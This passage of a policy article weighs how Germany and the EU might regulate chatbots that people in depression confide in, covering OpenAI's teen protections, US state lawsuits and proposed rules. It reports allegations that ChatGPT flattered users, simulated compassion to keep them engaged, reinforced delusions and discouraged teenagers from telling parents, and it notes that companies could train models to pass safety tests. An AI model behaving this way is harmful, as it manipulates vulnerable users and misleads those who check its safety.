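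Germany was still working out how to enforce the AI Act in 2026. In March, the Bundestag held a hearing on the law that implements the act, and the consumer federation vzbv submitted a statement to the hearing, *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026). In *KI verbraucherfreundlich regulieren* (2024), which is in the lobbying register, vzbv asks for an independent advisory council on AI and a simple way to complain to the future supervisory authority. Without a simple way to complain, people who think a chatbot has harmed them would have to work out for themselves which authority is responsible.

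### What OpenAI has changed since 2025

Most of OpenAI's new protections are for minors. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*, the company introduced controls in September 2025 that let parents link their account to their child's, and called them a step towards a system to predict users' ages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the system would estimate age from how people use ChatGPT and treat anyone it was unsure about as under 18, as iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT Gets Teen Safety Mode with Age Prediction, Parental Controls* (2025) reported. This means analysing how adults use ChatGPT as well as teenagers.

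A separate version for teenagers followed on 18 August 2026. As OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains, users who say they are between 13 and 17, or whom the system takes to be under 18, get it automatically. OpenAI lists these protections, among others:

- stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence
- reminders to take a break and to remember that ChatGPT is an AI
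- alerts to parents with a linked account in a few high-risk situations, now including signs of an eating disorder
- rules that ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings

In rare emergencies involving teenagers, OpenAI may also alert the police, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT for Teens*.

The last rule on the list addresses a risk that adults face too. Most of the depression-chat group felt something like closeness to the chatbot, yet only 16- and 17-year-olds, two of the 24 ages the foundation surveyed, would get the teenage version. Older users get break reminders and the crisis-line referrals that Rausch saw in her test, but OpenAI restricts them far less.

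Protections for teenagers depend largely on whether the system recognises their age and whether their parents have linked an account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) described limits in age prediction, automated protections and what parents can monitor. Alerts to parents may also miss many of the teenagers who need them. Most of the young chatbot users in RAND's survey had kept their conversations about mental health secret, and teenagers who want to keep them secret have little reason to agree to a linked account.

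### The American lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They accuse the company of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and having it simulate compassion so that people trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also claim that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others.

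Arizona also claims that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

The states rely on consumer protection law, which lets them avoid the question of whether ChatGPT is a medical device. They argue that OpenAI misled the public by presenting the product as safe without disclosing known risks. They want the courts to order changes to ChatGPT, impose penalties and award damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI.

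OpenAI replied that its age-specific protections lead the industry and that many other AI products lack them. It conceded that "no system can be perfect" and said it would continue to work with experts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also asked for policies that cover the whole industry instead of one company. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. We can learn little from that average about the few who spend hours talking about despair.

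The allegations may all concern events before August, when the version for teenagers appeared. The states doubt that this version is any safer. A week before the suits, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the teen version's protections did not work as intended.

Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and there are also dozens of private suits. A judgment in Iowa would not bind OpenAI in Germany, but the company might find it easier to change ChatGPT everywhere than to run a separate version for eight states. The trials could also force it to reveal internal data that researchers have never seen.

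### Age limits

Some organisations want to keep young people away from chatbots altogether. Common Sense Media urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it can offer a safe version for teenagers. One argument for age limits is that adolescents with depressive symptoms are the most likely to become attached to chatbots. In a study by the health insurer DAK-Gesundheit, a third of these adolescents thought a chatbot understood them better than a real person (*DAK-Suchtstudie untersucht Jugendtrend*, 2026).

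But a ban would also take away a tool that helps some young people. Germany's federal agency for protecting young people in the media, BzKJ (2026), notes that chatbots give children and adolescents room to sort out their thoughts and feelings, and that some deliberately use them to prepare for a conversation with a person or to look for further help. A ban would also be hard to enforce unless companies checked every user's identity.

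German organisations' calls for age limits have mostly concerned social media. DAK's chief executive, Andreas Storm, wants a social media law quickly, but for chatbots he proposes teaching media skills in schools. The federal chamber of psychotherapists, BPtK, called in November for a ban on social media for children under 14. Michael Hubmann, who heads the paediatricians' association, said that age limits alone would not solve the problem, but that its complexity did not justify going without regulation.

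An age limit of 14 or 16 would not have affected any respondent in the March 2026 survey.

### Rules against flattery and dependence

Rules on how chatbots behave would protect adults too. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Schutz vor den psychologischen und gesellschaftlichen Risiken von suchtfördernden und sykophantischen KI-Systemen* (2026) calls for protection from AI that binds users by flattering them, fostering emotional attachment and imitating a person. The digital rights group explicitly includes general language models in this demand. In response to vzbv's Forsa poll, consumer advocates demanded binding rules against digital dependence and manipulation, the magazine PRO (2026) reported. Kerstin Paschke, who leads the DAK study, wants stronger regulation, independent oversight and age-appropriate designs.

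This approach addresses the source of the problem, since a company that earns more when people stay longer has little reason to end a conversation at three in the morning. *When the chatbot becomes a therapist* quotes the chair of the psychoanalysts' association, Christine Bauriedl-Schmidt, who likewise warned of the economic interests behind the software. But flattery is hard to define in a law. A depressed person may only describe their symptoms if the chatbot replies warmly, and students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot Kai improved more. A rule that only made chatbots colder could therefore reduce the benefit along with the risk.

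The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could include such rules. The Commission planned to present a draft on 11 November 2026. Goutbeek wants the law to address the risks of advertising-funded AI. Its best-known aims have more to do with shopping. Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Digital Fairness Act* lists manipulative website design, subscription traps and misleading advertising by influencers. The researchers quoted in *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte* (Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues, 2026) also see gaps that the law could close. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objects that the law would add bureaucracy and wants authorities to enforce existing laws more consistently. That objection has some merit for chatbots, since the ban on manipulation is less than two years old. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the draft before it can protect anyone.

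Liability could put pressure on companies sooner. BEUC wants victims to be able to prove their case more easily and to receive compensation for psychological damage. A new EU directive on product liability partly meets these demands. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers software and medically recognised damage to psychological health, but only for products that companies put on the market after that date.

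### Compulsory tests and medical approval

Lawmakers could require companies to test how each new model replies to people in a crisis and to publish the results. This is feasible because OpenAI already publishes some tests of how its models respond to users under 18, including on self-harm. Whenever a company replaced its model, independent testers could repeat the tests within days, faster than any clinical trial could. But good replies to invented messages do not show that real users are safe, and companies could train their models to pass the tests.

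JCOTS, a commission of the Virginia legislature, studied two chatbot bills. Its *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends regulating design features instead of content, requiring transparency so that evidence builds up, and reviewing the effects of any law after it passes. Such a review would be useful in Germany too, since no one knows much about the harms.

Treating some chatbots as medical devices would go further. It would end the odd situation in which two companies offer the same conversation but only the one that declares a medical purpose has to prove anything. For chatbots that present themselves as therapists, this mostly requires authorities to apply existing law. Extending it to ChatGPT would have a serious drawback. OpenAI would need clinical evidence for a model that it replaces every few months, and the easiest way to avoid this would be to make ChatGPT refuse to discuss depression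 and give users a helpline number instead, including those who had confided in nobody else.

Neither the psychiatric society DGPPN nor the psychotherapists' assembly has resolved this problem, because their demands concern AI that professionals use in treatment.

### Leaving adults free to choose

Altman has defended giving teenagers more protection while letting adults keep their privacy and freedom. Adults are free to buy untested self-help books and to decide against therapy. Trials suggest that chatbots can ease mild symptoms a little, and nobody has shown that they commonly make depression worse, so a ban would remove a probable small benefit to prevent an unproven harm. Strict monitoring could also drive away people who use a chatbot because they have no one else to talk to.

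Depression weakens this argument because it changes how people judge their own situation. Someone convinced that no treatment can help them may freely choose ChatGPT over a doctor, but would choose differently once the episode had passed. Free choice also requires information that users do not have. OpenAI knows how conversations about suicide usually develop and could find out how often people return in a worse state, but the 24-year-old woman has to decide without this information.
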